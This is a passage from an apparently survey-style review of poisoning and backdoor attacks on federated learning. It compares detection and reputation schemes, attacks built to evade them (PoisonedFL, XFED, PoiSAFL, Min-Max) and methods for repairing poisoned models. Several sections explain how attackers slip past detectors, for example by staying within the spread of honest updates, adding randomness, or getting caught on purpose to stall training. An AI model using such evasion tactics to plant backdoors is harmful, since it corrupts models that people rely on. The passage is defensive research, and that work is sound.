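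In two versions of *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), another defence for language models, the server updates each client's security rating only in the first 20 rounds and then freezes it. The defence can begin early because it uses a classifier trained in advance on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. Once the ratings are frozen, however, a client that turns malicious keeps its good rating, and an honest client with a bad rating can't improve it.

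A server can also watch continuously and act only when there are signs of an attack. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) compares models across rounds and checks individual clients only if that comparison looks suspicious. It then excludes clients whose scores are more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. If honest scores follow a bell curve, at most 2.7% of honest clients exceed two standard deviations, and at most 0.15% exceed three. In *DP2Guard* (2025), the server sorts clients into two groups but excludes the smaller one only if the gap between the groups is large compared with the spread within them. This avoids the problem with DeFL's vote, which flags a client as malicious even when there is no attack.

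### Reducing weight and excluding clients

Reducing a suspicious client's weight works only if the server also limits the size of updates. In the example with nine honest clients sending +1 and one attacker sending −9, giving the attacker a tenth of the normal weight raises the average from 0 to 0.89. The attacker can cancel this by sending −90. If the server first shortens every update to the median length, as FLARE does, the attacker's update becomes −1 however large it was, and the average is 0.98. With the size limit but no reduction in weight, the average would be 0.8.

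This combination suits the first rounds best. It doesn't require the server to judge any client correctly. A wrongly suspected client loses part of its influence for a few rounds, and the server can restore its weight later. The combination is less safe against a backdoor, which honest training may never erase.

Permanent exclusion needs repeated evidence. In *DROP* (2025), penalties accumulate over rounds so that a few false alarms don't permanently exclude an honest client. In Liu and Papadimitratos's FedTrident, a client starts with a rating of 0.80 and gains 0.05 for each clean round, up to a maximum of 1. Each time the server flags the client, its rating falls by 0.15 times the number of consecutive flags so far. Three flags in a row lower the rating by 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.90, so an attacker that poisons every update from the start is excluded after its third. With 20 of 100 clients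 picked per round, the third update comes about 10 rounds after the first.

Waiting for the third flag can keep many more honest clients in training. Each honest client takes part in about 12 of FedTrident's 60 rounds. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest updates at random, a server that excluded clients after one flag would exclude 46% of the honest clients by the end. Under FedTrident's rule, it would exclude fewer than one in 1,000.

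However, FedTrident would exclude an honest client as quickly as an attacker if the client's unusual data caused it to be flagged every time. If a server has no other way to tell such clients from attackers, it is better to reduce their weight than to exclude them. The server must still immediately reject any update large enough to plant a backdoor in one round, but it can decide later whether to exclude the sender.

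## Tests with attackers who try to stay hidden

An attacker who knows that the server is looking for poisoned updates can do less damage in order to stay in training longer. Detectors flag a client because its updates lie far from other clients' updates, because its behaviour changes between rounds, or because it resembles other clients too closely. Each way of hiding removes one of these signals but usually weakens the attack.

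### Staying within the spread of honest updates

The older attacks hide among the natural differences between honest updates. In A Little Is Enough, from 2019, the malicious clients send roughly the average honest update, shifted by less than one standard deviation in each parameter. Min-Max and Min-Sum, from 2021, instead limit how far the whole update is from the honest ones. *A Robust and Efficient Federated Learning Algorithm against Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks*, by Yang, Gu and He, defines a Min-Max update as one that is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum puts a similar limit on the sum of squared distances.

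These limits allow large malicious shifts when a model has many parameters. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of p parameters, with standard deviation s. Two honest updates are then about s√(2p) apart. A malicious update made by adding a shift of length D to the honest average is about √(ps² + D²) from each honest one, so Min-Max allows a shift of up to s√p. With 10,000 parameters, that is 100 times the honest standard deviation in any single direction. A server could detect this shift immediately if it checked the right direction, but not by comparing the distances between whole updates.

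Results from later tests differ on how much harm these attacks do. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, let the attackers see every honest update. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, had the attackers choose in each round whether to poison. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, showed the attackers only the updates of the clients they controlled. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, let the attackers act only in the last 50 of 250 rounds. The table shows the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, with the median as the defence.

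| Test | Malicious clients | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max or Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 17% | 0 | 20 (Min-Max) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% | 30 | 30 (Min-Max) |
| Mouri and colleagues | 20% | 19 | 20 (Min-Max) |
| Pang and colleagues | 20% | 1 | 1 (Min-Sum) |

The test with the fewest malicious clients shows the largest losses. The cause is unclear because the tests also differ in their models, number of clients and length of training. Still, a defence that works against one of these attacks in one set-up may fail in another.

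A detector can increase the damage an attack does. On handwritten digits, the Min-Max attack raised the error rate from 4.7% to 8.5% when Xie and colleagues combined updates using the median alone. They also tested FLDetector, which compares each client's updates with predictions based on its past updates. When they removed the clients it flagged before taking the median, the error rate reached 95.2%. FLDetector had probably removed honest clients and left mostly attackers. An update built from the average of many honest ones changes more smoothly than any single client's, so the attackers may have looked more consistent than the honest clients.

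Attackers who can't see honest updates do much less harm. Xie and colleagues tested attackers who had to wait 40 rounds before attacking, then used the global models from those rounds to reconstruct artificial training data for their attacks. With median aggregation, the Min-Max attack raised the error rate on digits only to 4.8%, barely above normal.

### Pushing weakly in one direction

Many attacks partly cancel themselves out, because an attacker who recalculates the most harmful update in each round may raise a parameter in one round and lower it in the next. Xie and colleagues tracked one such attack on a model that classified handwritten digits, with the trimmed mean as the defence. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10% of the parameters changed direction between rounds, and the model had a high error rate. Later, more than 40% changed direction, and the model recovered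 although the attack continued. The attack was probably steadier at first because the honest updates it opposed were steadier too. Attacks of this kind may therefore do most harm early in training.

PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues' attack, picks a random direction at the start and pushes the global model that way every round. It weakens the push if the model stops moving in that direction. The attack uses fake clients that have access only to the global models, with no information about the defence or the honest clients' data. Any one push can look ordinary, but the pushes add up, as in the theoretical model with running totals.

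The main tests added 240 fake clients to 1,200 honest ones, and a tenth of the combined pool trained in each round. PoisonedFL raised the error rate by at least 16 percentage points under each of eight defences on five datasets, and often left the model no more accurate than random guessing. FLDetector monitored all clients for 300 rounds and flagged none of the attackers, because their updates were consistent enough to pass its test. Other defences caught many poisoned updates without stopping the attack. On a dataset of shopping records, Multi-Krum rejected about 68% of the poisoned updates and FLAME about 56%, but the rest all pushed the model in the same direction.

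Mouri and colleagues repeated the attack and found far smaller losses. The table compares the accuracy lost on handwritten digits, in percentage points.

| Defence | Xie and colleagues, 6,000 rounds | Mouri and colleagues, 275 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 82 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | 87 | 14 |
| Multi-Krum | 73 | 5 |
| FLTrust | 85 | 7 |
| FLAME | 86 | 4 |

Mouri and colleagues say that PoisonedFL is sensitive to its settings and works poorly when a small, fixed group of clients trains in every round. The length of training probably matters too, since a weak push needs time to add up. In another of their tests, with 10,000 clients and 500 rounds on the shopping records, PoisonedFL caused drops of 41 to 62 points under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, close to what Xie and colleagues found on the same records. The two teams' results differ for FLTrust, which relies on clean data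 held by the server. Xie and colleagues measured a drop of 46 points, while Mouri and colleagues measured a drop of 4.

Xie and colleagues also built two detectors to catch PoisonedFL. One flags clients whose updates rarely change direction between consecutive rounds, and the other flags clients whose updates stay unusually close to one another. Both caught the original attack. When the attackers added some randomness to their updates, both detectors failed and the attack still did severe damage. The second detector failed even though the server knew how many clients were fake.

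None of these eight defences keeps a running total of each client's updates. In theory, a running total is a good way to detect a steady push, and a little randomness would barely affect it. An attacker might still evade it by replacing old fake clients with new ones. But it is the obvious defence to try, and PoisonedFL's success against the eight defences is little evidence that it would beat this one.

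### Avoiding likeness between attackers

Malicious clients that collude often send nearly identical updates. FoolsGold, an older defence, therefore reduces the weight of clients whose updates are unusually similar. Mouri and colleagues propose XFED, an attack in which the malicious clients never communicate. Each one trains on its own data and then sends an update that opposes the result, so the attackers' updates differ from one another as honest updates do. Each attacker uses how much the global model has been changing to judge how far it can go without being detected.

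With 20% of clients malicious, XFED cost the following numbers of percentage points.

| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 36 | 54 |
| FLAME | 79 | 68 |
| SignGuard | 81 | 28 |
| Multi-Krum | 13 | 22 |
| Median | 12 | 26 |
| FLTrust | 7 | 9 |

On the digits, FoolsGold had held Min-Max and PoisonedFL to losses of about 4 points, so avoiding similarity clearly helped the attacker there. On a larger set of handwritten letters and digits, avoiding similarity made no difference, and XFED and Min-Max each caused a loss of about 7 points. FoolsGold was also erratic, doing badly against a few attackers, better against more, and worse again as their share rose further.

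Two simple rules, the median and Multi-Krum, limited XFED better than FLAME did. FLAME removes outliers and averages the rest, so an attacker who doesn't look like an outlier gets nearly full influence. The median limits every client's influence, suspicious or not. A server that relies on detection in the first rounds therefore has reason to use a robust rule instead of a plain average to combine the updates it accepts.

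Mouri and colleagues also report a loss of 81 points on the digits under FreqFed, but they may not have tested the defence that Fereidooni and colleagues designed. The method they describe tracks how often each client changes individual parameters, whereas the original applies a discrete cosine transform to the parameters of a single round.

Experiments with XFED at different strengths illustrate how hiding limits the damage an attack does. Under FLAME, a cautious version lowered accuracy on the digits by 34 points and the standard version by 79. A much more aggressive version lowered it by only 2, presumably because FLAME caught it. However, the aggressive version lowered accuracy by only 10 points under plain averaging, which filters nothing and should have suffered most, so detection can't be the whole explanation.

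FLTrust held up best, but it depends on the quality of the server's data. On the shopping records, with a well-balanced server sample of 100 examples, the model reached 73.9% accuracy without an attack, and XFED lowered that by 8.8 points. When 90% of the sample came from one class, accuracy without an attack was only 60.2%, and XFED lowered it by 17.1 points.

The XFED attack could probably start early, because an attacker that stored only the last few global models did about as much damage as one that stored 36. However, the attack's estimate of how much honest models differ is supposed to become accurate only after those models have begun to converge. The reported losses are also averages over the last tenth of training, so they don't show how well the attack hides in the first rounds.

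### Hiding among late updates

Some servers don't wait for slow clients and instead combine, at regular intervals, whatever updates have arrived. A slow client's update may therefore start from a global model that is several rounds old. Honest updates then differ more than usual, even if all clients hold similar data, and a server that rejected every unusual update would exclude its slow clients.

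The PoiSAFL attack exploits the server's tolerance of outdated updates by keeping the malicious models' loss and their distance from the global model roughly within the range of the most outdated honest models. Pang and colleagues tested it against eight defences with 60 clients, 20% of them malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 13 to 59 points when clients held similar data and by 20 to 78 points when the data were non-IID. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 14 to 57 points. The losses grew when the server accepted older updates.

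This success comes partly from hiding and partly from sending more updates. The attacker makes every malicious client report in every round, while honest clients take one to six rounds to report. The 48 honest clients so send about 20 updates per round, and the 12 malicious ones send 12. Malicious clients are 20% of all clients but supply nearly 40% of the updates. The attacks that Pang and colleagues used for comparison didn't have this advantage. A server could respond by limiting how often each client may contribute, or by checking slow clients that suddenly become fast.

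The attack began at round 100 of 150 on Fashion-MNIST and at round 200 of 250 on CIFAR-10, and continued to the end. So fifty rounds were enough to ruin a model that had trained normally until then. No clean rounds followed, so the losses don't show how long the damage would have lasted.

### Behaving honestly part of the time

An attacker can also behave honestly at first and attack later, as in the "pretence" attack of Al Mallah and colleagues. A server that checks clients only in the first rounds will miss such an attack.

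Tracking clients' behavior across rounds works against such attackers only if they can't use earlier good behavior to offset later attacks. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, every client starts with the highest possible reputation, 1. The server multiplies it by a penalty factor after a bad round and by a factor slightly above 1 after a good one, capping it at 1. Even a hundred honest rounds before the first attack therefore can't raise a client's reputation. If the factors were 0.5 and 1.05, for example, a client would need 15 good rounds to make up for one bad one, so an attacker could poison only about one in 16 of its rounds without its reputation falling over time.

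Because this method judges whole rounds, every client that trained in a bad round loses reputation, including the honest ones. If 10% of clients are malicious and ten train in each round, an honest client shares 61% of its rounds with at least one attacker. Attackers who poison every time still lose reputation faster, and the server then picks them less often, which lets the honest clients recover. An attacker who poisons rarely is harder to distinguish from the honest clients it trains with.

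Malicious clients can also take turns attacking. In the theoretical model with running totals, attacking in a quarter of the rounds is equivalent to pushing a quarter as hard in all of them, so the server needs 16 times as many rounds to catch each client. But only a quarter of the malicious clients are then active in any round, so the attacker needs four times as many clients to do the same harm.

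Detectors that trust the larger of two groups have particular trouble when the number of attackers changes from round to round. *DROP* estimates that, in one setting, random client selection alone would give malicious clients the majority in about a third of rounds. Tracking each client's reputation over many rounds limits the harm, because the detector still flags the right clients in most rounds.

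Zhang and colleagues developed EnCAgg to defend against attackers who change their behaviour. It doesn't assume that most clients are honest, but the server has to know at least two that certainly are. In each round, the server reduces all updates to the two directions in which they vary most. It then groups nearby updates, using the distances between the known honest clients' updates to decide what counts as near, and keeps the group that best matches those clients. A second grouping recovers honest updates that the first one left out. The server judges each round separately, so it needs no record of past behaviour or initial period without attacks, and earlier good behaviour doesn't help an attacker.

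In the tests, each malicious client decided in every round whether to poison. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy without an attack. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, its accuracy was 81.0% when 10% of clients were malicious and 80.7% when 60% were. At 60%, FLTrust fell to 20.2% and the other defences to about 17%.

These results rest on the strong assumption that the server may know up to half of the honest clients. It could train on those clients alone, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare EnCAgg with this option, so it's unclear how much the method gains by including the rest. If an attacker takes over one of the trusted clients, the reference becomes unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the attackers chose to behave honestly, or what happened when they never did, so we can't tell how much damage an attacker gives up by behaving honestly.

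### Attackers who know the defence

A test with attackers who don't know the defence shows the best case for the server. When Pang and colleagues told the attacker what type of defence the server used, the PoiSAFL attack could drop the precautions it didn't need. On Fashion-MNIST with similar data, the average loss over the eight defences rose from 34 to 69 points. Much of the protection had therefore come from the attacker's uncertainty. A server loses that protection if it uses a published defence and the attacker finds out which one.

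Zhang and colleagues gave the attackers both EnCAgg's rules and the honest updates. The attackers could then stay close to honest clients in the two directions that the server checks, which are those where updates vary most, and deviate in the others. With 60% of clients malicious, accuracy was still 94.7%, compared with 73.1% under plain averaging. EnCAgg limits this tactic to some extent, because a large deviation in an unchecked direction would cause the server to check that direction. Attackers can deviate further without being checked when honest updates vary a lot, as they do in the first rounds.

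Yang and colleagues tested their defence, FedDet, against six attacks tailored to it. FedDet splits each model into layers and scales every client's layers to the median length, so that an attacker can't concentrate a large change in one layer. It excludes no clients, so honest clients with unusual data stay in training, but so do attackers.

### Which attackers early detection misses

Attackers who keep their updates within the spread of honest clients' updates are the most serious problem for early detection, because that spread is usually widest in the first rounds. If the attackers also act independently, the server loses another signal it could have used from round 1, the similarities between their updates. The best remedy in these tests is a trustworthy reference, either clean data on the server or clients known to be honest, but many servers have neither.

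A weak, steady attack also escapes early detection, but it does little harm in the meantime. Even after 275 rounds on the digits dataset, PoisonedFL had lowered accuracy by at most 14 points under the defences in the comparison. A server that detects it in round 100 instead of round 5 may therefore lose little, provided that it keeps checking and its detector accumulates evidence over time. Having malicious clients take turns also delays detection, but it weakens the attack unless the attacker controls many more clients.

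Early detection cannot find an attacker who has not yet attacked. The honest clients' early work is safe until the attack starts, but PoiSAFL's late start shows how quickly it can be lost afterwards. Protection against such attackers depends on how fast the server reacts to the first poisoned update, in whichever round it arrives. Apart from FLDetector's 300 rounds without a correct flag, these tests report final accuracy rather than detection delay, so they largely do not measure that speed.

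## Experiments on repairing a model after late detection

Excluding an attacker leaves its earlier updates in the global model, but late detection matters less if the server can repair the model cheaply.

The simplest remedy is to keep training and let updates from honest clients correct the damage, which often works against flipped labels but fails against many backdoors. The server can also resume training from a global model saved before the attack (rollback), or subtract the excluded client's contributions. Retraining from the first round with the remaining clients is the most reliable remedy and requires the most computation.

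### Subtracting the attacker's updates

Subtracting the attacker's updates does not exactly undo the attack, because honest clients compute their own updates from the poisoned model. Suppose the model starts at 0 and the right answer is 10. In each round, nine honest clients each send a tenth of the remaining distance, and an attacker sends −9. The updates cancel, so the model stays at 0 and the honest clients send +1 in every round. The table shows the model after the server subtracts the attacker's share of the averages, alongside the model that the honest clients would have reached alone.

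| Rounds before exclusion | After subtraction | Without the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 27.0 | 9.6 |

Without the attacker, the honest updates would have shrunk as the model approached 10. After 30 rounds, subtraction leaves the model further from the right answer than the attack did.

FedTrident, the defence for road-condition models, repairs the model this way as soon as it puts a client on its blacklist:

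repaired model = current model − (sum of the client's accepted updates) / (average number of updates accepted per round)

The sum includes only updates that the detector let through, since the others never reached the model. The server keeps one running total per client, so storage doesn't grow with the detection delay. Liu and Papadimitratos note that the approximation is better when the server excludes the attacker early.

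The FedTrident paper tested the method's three parts with 100 simulated vehicles, 30 of them malicious, over 60 rounds. In one test, the attackers relabelled water-covered roads as dry. The table shows the results for ResNet-18.

| Version | Water recognised | Water classified as dry | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 61.0% | 14.0% | 83.3% |
| Detection and exclusion | 75.0% | 3.8% | 84.7% |
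| Detection, exclusion and repair | 88.0% | 1.7% | 85.2% |

Averaged over three networks and three tasks, exclusion raised recall of the attacked class by 11.3 percentage points and repair added another 4.8, so most of the benefit came from exclusion. The repaired model in the table recognised water better than a model trained without an attack, which scored 72.3%. Subtraction may have overcorrected, making the model too likely to classify a road as water-covered. Liu and Papadimitratos didn't vary the detection delay, so the test doesn't show how soon subtraction stops helping.

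### Rolling back to an earlier model

Rollback is exact if the server has a saved model that it knows is clean. Suppose the server saves the model every ten rounds, an attack starts in round 37, and the server detects it in round 60. Returning to the model saved in round 30 means repeating 30 rounds. But as Cao and colleagues point out, the server may not know when the attack began, and then only the initial model is certain to be clean.

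Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, propose a method called Crab that accepts a slightly poisoned starting point. It has three stages:

1. During training, the server stores the 60% of rounds in which the global model changed most. In each of these rounds, it keeps the updates of the 70% of clients whose direction was closest to the average.
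2. After detection, it estimates how much the malicious clients had influenced each stored model. It returns to the latest one for which this influence is at most 30% of the honest clients' influence.
3. The honest clients train again from there. The server uses the direction of each new update but gives it the length of the stored one.

In tests with 20 clients and 40 rounds, Crab rolled the model back to between rounds 5 and 7 when few clients were malicious, and to round 2 or 3 when half were. Rollback therefore preserved at most seven rounds of training, though it would preserve much more if an attack started late.

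With half the clients planting a backdoor, accuracy on handwritten digits had fallen to 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. The choice of starting point mattered. In a separate test, raising the permitted influence from 10% to 30% lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 80.5%, but raising it to 90% made accuracy clearly lower and erratic.

Crab's storage rule could also hide an attack. If nine clients send +1 and an attacker sends −1, the attacker's update points away from the average, so the server probably doesn't store it. The update still lowered the average from 1 to 0.8, although Jiang and colleagues treat a missing update as a sign of negligible influence.

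### FedRecover

FedRecover, which Cao and colleagues presented in 2022, retrains from the initial model but replaces most of the clients' work with estimates. During the original training, the server stores every global model and every client's update. After it has identified the malicious clients, it replays the training without them:

1. In the first 20 rounds, the remaining clients compute new updates as usual.
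2. After that, the server estimates each client's update from the one it stored for the same round.
3. In every tenth round, the clients compute exact updates, which correct the model and improve later estimates.
4. If any number in an estimate is abnormally large, the server asks that client for an exact update.
5. In the last five rounds, all updates are exact.

The estimate is

estimated update = stored update + C × (repaired model − old model)

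where C, as in FLDetector's formula, describes how updates change as the model moves. Cao and colleagues found that using one C for all clients, as FLDetector does, could leave the repaired model little better than guessing, so FedRecover estimates it separately for each client.

In the example where the right answer is 10, the server has stored +1 for every honest client in every round, and C is −0.1. When the repaired model reaches 4.1, the estimate is 1 − 0.1 × 4.1 = 0.59, which is what an honest client would send. Without the correction, the server would add 1 every round, and the model would reach 30 after 30 rounds. Replaying stored updates without correction also failed in the experiments, producing models that performed close to random guessing.

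In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. After 2,000 rounds of poisoned training, FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on normal images. FedRecover saved the clients 88% of retraining's computation and communication. This fits the schedule, which requires 222 exact updates (20 + 197 + 5) from each client, plus a few to replace abnormal estimates, while retraining requires 2,000. The saving was smaller when clients' data differed more, because more estimates looked abnormal.

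Cao and colleagues also proved that the repaired model ends up close to the retrained one if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. For small learning rates, the distance between the two models is at most about 2M/μ, where M is the largest estimation error and μ is the lowest curvature. In a neural network, the curvature can be close to zero in some directions, which makes the bound too large to be useful. The work on FL-WBC found that poison also lasts longest in these flat directions.

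### Repair without replaying the training

More recent methods start from the poisoned model, so honest clients don't have to repeat most of the training. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* presents one called FAUN. The server averages each malicious client's last ten updates and adjusts the result to make it as harmful as possible on a small set of clean examples. It subtracts this exaggerated attack from the model in each of the first ten repair rounds, while honest clients continue training. Another 40 rounds of ordinary training follow. (The printed formula appears to have a sign error, since it would push the model further in the attacker's direction.)

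In the paper's main test, 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, trained a model on handwritten digits for 200 rounds. An untargeted attack left the model with 70.4% accuracy, and a separate backdoor attack succeeded 99.8% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Backdoor success | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 338–376 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 744–790 s |
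| Retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |

FedRecover took longer than retraining because the server has to calculate the estimates. However, these times come from simulations. With real phones, waiting for clients could take longer than the server's calculations, which would favour FedRecover. The comparison may also be unfair to Crab, since the paper describes Crab as starting from scratch although rollback is one of its main features.

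On CIFAR-10, FAUN raised accuracy from 31.3% after the untargeted attack to 82.2%, close to the 84.5% that retraining reached. But its short memory could be a weakness, because an attacker who poisons the model early and then behaves honestly for ten rounds leaves the server with only harmless updates to subtract.

*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses only the last round's models. In selected layers, the server zeroes the large parameters on which malicious and honest clients differ most, and honest clients then train the model for a few more rounds. Romandini and colleagues report that this reduced the malicious influence to about the level left by retraining, under both label flipping and backdoors, while preserving performance on honest data. A client that has stopped attacking by the last round would presumably escape this method too.

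Another approach limits how much training a repair has to cover. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), the server divides training into windows and repairs a window when it detects malicious clients in it. As in FedRecover, honest clients send exact updates at the start and end of the repair, and the server uses stored information in between. This should work well if the server detects attackers promptly, but if it catches one several windows late, the earlier windows may still contain poison.

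### How the cost grows with detection delay

None of these experiments compares the same repair after different detection delays, but FedRecover's schedule lets us calculate the clients' work. The next table shows how many updates each honest client must compute to bring the model back to the round when the attack was detected. It assumes that the attack starts in round 1, all clients take part in every round and no estimates look abnormal.

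| Round of detection | Retraining | FedRecover | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 27 | 46% |
| 200 | 200 | 42 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 222 | 89% |

With retraining, detecting the attacker in round 200 instead of round 2,000 saves each honest client 1,800 updates. FedRecover reduces that saving to 180 updates, which removes about nine-tenths of this benefit of early detection. If the attacker is detected in the first 25 rounds, FedRecover has no advantage over retraining, which is simpler.

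Storage also grows with the delay. Cao and colleagues needed up to 200 GB in their experiments and estimate about 100 TB, or 1 MB per update, for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds with a small image network. If the server detected the attackers after ten rounds of participation instead of 100, it would need about 10 TB. Crab's selection rule cuts the number of stored updates to 42%. FAUN needs only the last ten rounds, but the server has to keep every client's updates for those rounds because it doesn't yet know which clients are malicious. Stored updates are also a privacy risk, since someone who breaks into the server could use them to reconstruct clients' data.

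Late repair can also lose the contributions of honest clients who left before it began. If 0.5% of the remaining clients leave in each round, 12% are gone by round 25 and 63% by round 200. Retraining loses everything they contributed, and so does FedRecover, because it needs new updates from a client to correct that client's old ones. FedTrident and FAUN start from the current model, which retains at least some of what it learned from departed clients. When clients come and go, keeping those contributions may matter more than saving computation.

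The server could instead fine-tune the poisoned model on its own clean data. In Cao and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, fine-tuning needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover, and it worked much worse when the mix of digits in those examples differed from the mix in the clients' data.

### When cheap repair is not enough

Repair depends on how accurately the detector identifies attackers. When the server wrongly excludes an honest client, subtraction or retraining also removes that client's past contribution. Attackers that the detector misses can poison the repair. Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover still matched retraining in most tests with missed attackers, except when the server used plain averaging and at least 40% of the malicious clients went undetected. However, missed attackers can also poison retraining, so matching it does not show that the repaired model is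 clean. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) presents BadUnlearn, an attack designed for the repair phase that compromised FedRecover. The paper's repair method, UnlearnGuard, withstood the attacks in its tests.

Repair also can't undo what a poisoned model has already done. If cars have been using a model that classifies uneven roads as smooth, correcting the server's copy doesn't reverse their earlier decisions, and cars that miss the next download keep the faulty model. Repairing an unreleased model can still cause delay because, as Romandini and colleagues note, nobody can safely use it during retraining. Early detection is therefore most valuable when people use the model while training continues.

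An attacker can exploit the repair process by getting caught on purpose. If each repair takes 50 rounds and a new malicious client triggers one every 50 rounds, the server is always repairing the model. FedUP limits how often repair can run, which prevents this but could delay the response to a genuine second attack.

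## What is known from deployed systems

The experiments described so far mostly used between ten and a few hundred clients, and in many of them every client trained in every round. They resemble a group of hospitals or banks training a model together, not a keyboard app with millions of users. Some systems also hide clients' updates from the server, which rules out most detectors.

### Ten hospitals and a million phones

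*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) describes federated systems whose clients are institutions as having at most 100 clients, all of which train in every round. If the clients are hospitals, the server has ten updates from each hospital after ten rounds, which is as much history as FLDetector needs.

Suppose instead that there are 1,000,000 phones and the server picks 1,000 of them at random in each of 2,000 rounds. Each phone takes part twice on average. About 135,000 phones never take part, and only about 46 take part ten times or more. A detector that needs ten updates from the same client would therefore almost never get them. FedTrident, which excludes a client after three flags in a row, could exclude at most a third of the malicious phones, because the others take part fewer than three times.

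In the first 50 rounds, there is even less history to use, because more than 97% of updates come from phones that have never sent one before. An early detector for phones therefore has to judge each update on its own or compare it with updates from other phones.

Excluding malicious senders also works less well with phones than with hospitals. If the server bars each malicious phone right after its first poisoned update, 43% of the poisoned updates still reach the model, because most phones would have sent only one or two. A malicious hospital would have sent 2,000, so barring it after the first stops all the rest. With phones, the server gains more from rejecting poisoned updates as they arrive than from identifying which phones to exclude.

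### Secure aggregation

Someone who obtains a client's update can sometimes reconstruct training images from it almost pixel by pixel. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

One common method hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out. Suppose clients A and B each have an update of +1 and a malicious client C has −9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of the two adds and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 5, A and C choose 20, and B and C choose 7, the clients send:

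- A: 1 + 5 + 20 = 26
- B: 1 − 5 + 7 = 3
- C: −9 − 20 − 7 = −36

The total is −7, the same as the sum of the real updates, but the server can't work out any single update. Real systems use much larger random numbers, and the clients share backup information so that the server can still compute the sum if a client disconnects.

The server can detect that −7 is a strange result for three clients who should all be sending about +1, but it can't identify who caused it. The median, Krum, FreqFed and FLDetector all need individual updates, so none of them works here in its ordinary form. Repair methods that subtract or replay a client's updates also need them, but the server can still roll back to an earlier global model. It can also test the global model on its own data. Behfar and Mortier propose training several copies of the model on different groups of clients, which might also work because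 it compares models rather than clients.

Secure aggregation protects only confidentiality. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation does nothing to stop a client from submitting a malicious update.

### Checking updates that the server can't see

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update obeys a rule, usually a limit on size, without revealing the update. The server could measure unencrypted updates itself, but *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption complicates even this check.

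Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, present a system for doing it with a single server:

1. Each client encrypts its update with a secret key and sends it to the server, with proofs that the update's total length and its largest single value are within set limits.
2. The client also splits its key into pieces for a committee of helper clients (512 in the tests). The server discards clients whose proofs fail, and the helpers report faulty pieces.
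3. The helpers add up the pieces from the remaining clients. The server uses these sums to reconstruct the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates.

With Armadillo, each client needs about one second of computation on an Apple M4 processor and sends 166 KB for a model with about 1,000 parameters. For about 16,000 parameters, it needs about 15 seconds and sends 660 KB. ResNet-18, the image network in many of the experiments above, has about 11 million parameters. If both computation time and data sent kept growing at this rate, each client would need nearly three hours per round and would send more than 350 MB. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and consider very large ones out of scope.

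The number of exchanges between server and clients also matters, because phones can disconnect at any point. Armadillo needs three per training round. The most comparable earlier method, ACORN-robust, needs 9 to 13 with 500 to 2,000 clients. Some other methods abort the whole aggregation when they detect cheating, so a malicious client can block a round by cheating.

A limit on update size restricts the damage an attacker can do and makes it much harder to plant a backdoor in a single round with a greatly enlarged update. It doesn't expose an attacker who keeps to it, and it does little against attacks whose updates are already within the normal range, such as A Little Is Enough.

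*SLVR* (2025) checks an update's effect on accuracy as well as its length. Several parties jointly compute on the updates without seeing them. They reject any update whose length exceeds a multiple of the median, and they compare the accuracy of the client's model with that of the previous global model on other clients' validation data. The accuracy check could catch many untargeted attacks from the first round, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because ordinary validation data don't contain the trigger.

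*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups similar updates under encryption. Each client splits its update among several servers so that no server can read it alone. The servers compare every pair of updates, sort them into groups and average each group separately. Each client receives only its own group's average, so the servers don't need to identify the malicious groups, and the method can work even when most clients are malicious. However, honest clients with different data may end up in separate groups and no longer benefit from each other's training.

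With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each round of MUDGUARD took 48 seconds and sent 5,909 MB of data, compared with about 24 seconds and 758 MB without protection. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy was on average within about 0.8% of the accuracy of ordinary training without an attack, and targeted attacks succeeded at most about 5% of the time. The time is manageable, but the system sends almost eight times as much data and requires more than two servers, most of which must be honest. Ma and colleagues argue that organisations rarely have truly independent servers and that industry has consistently used a single server.

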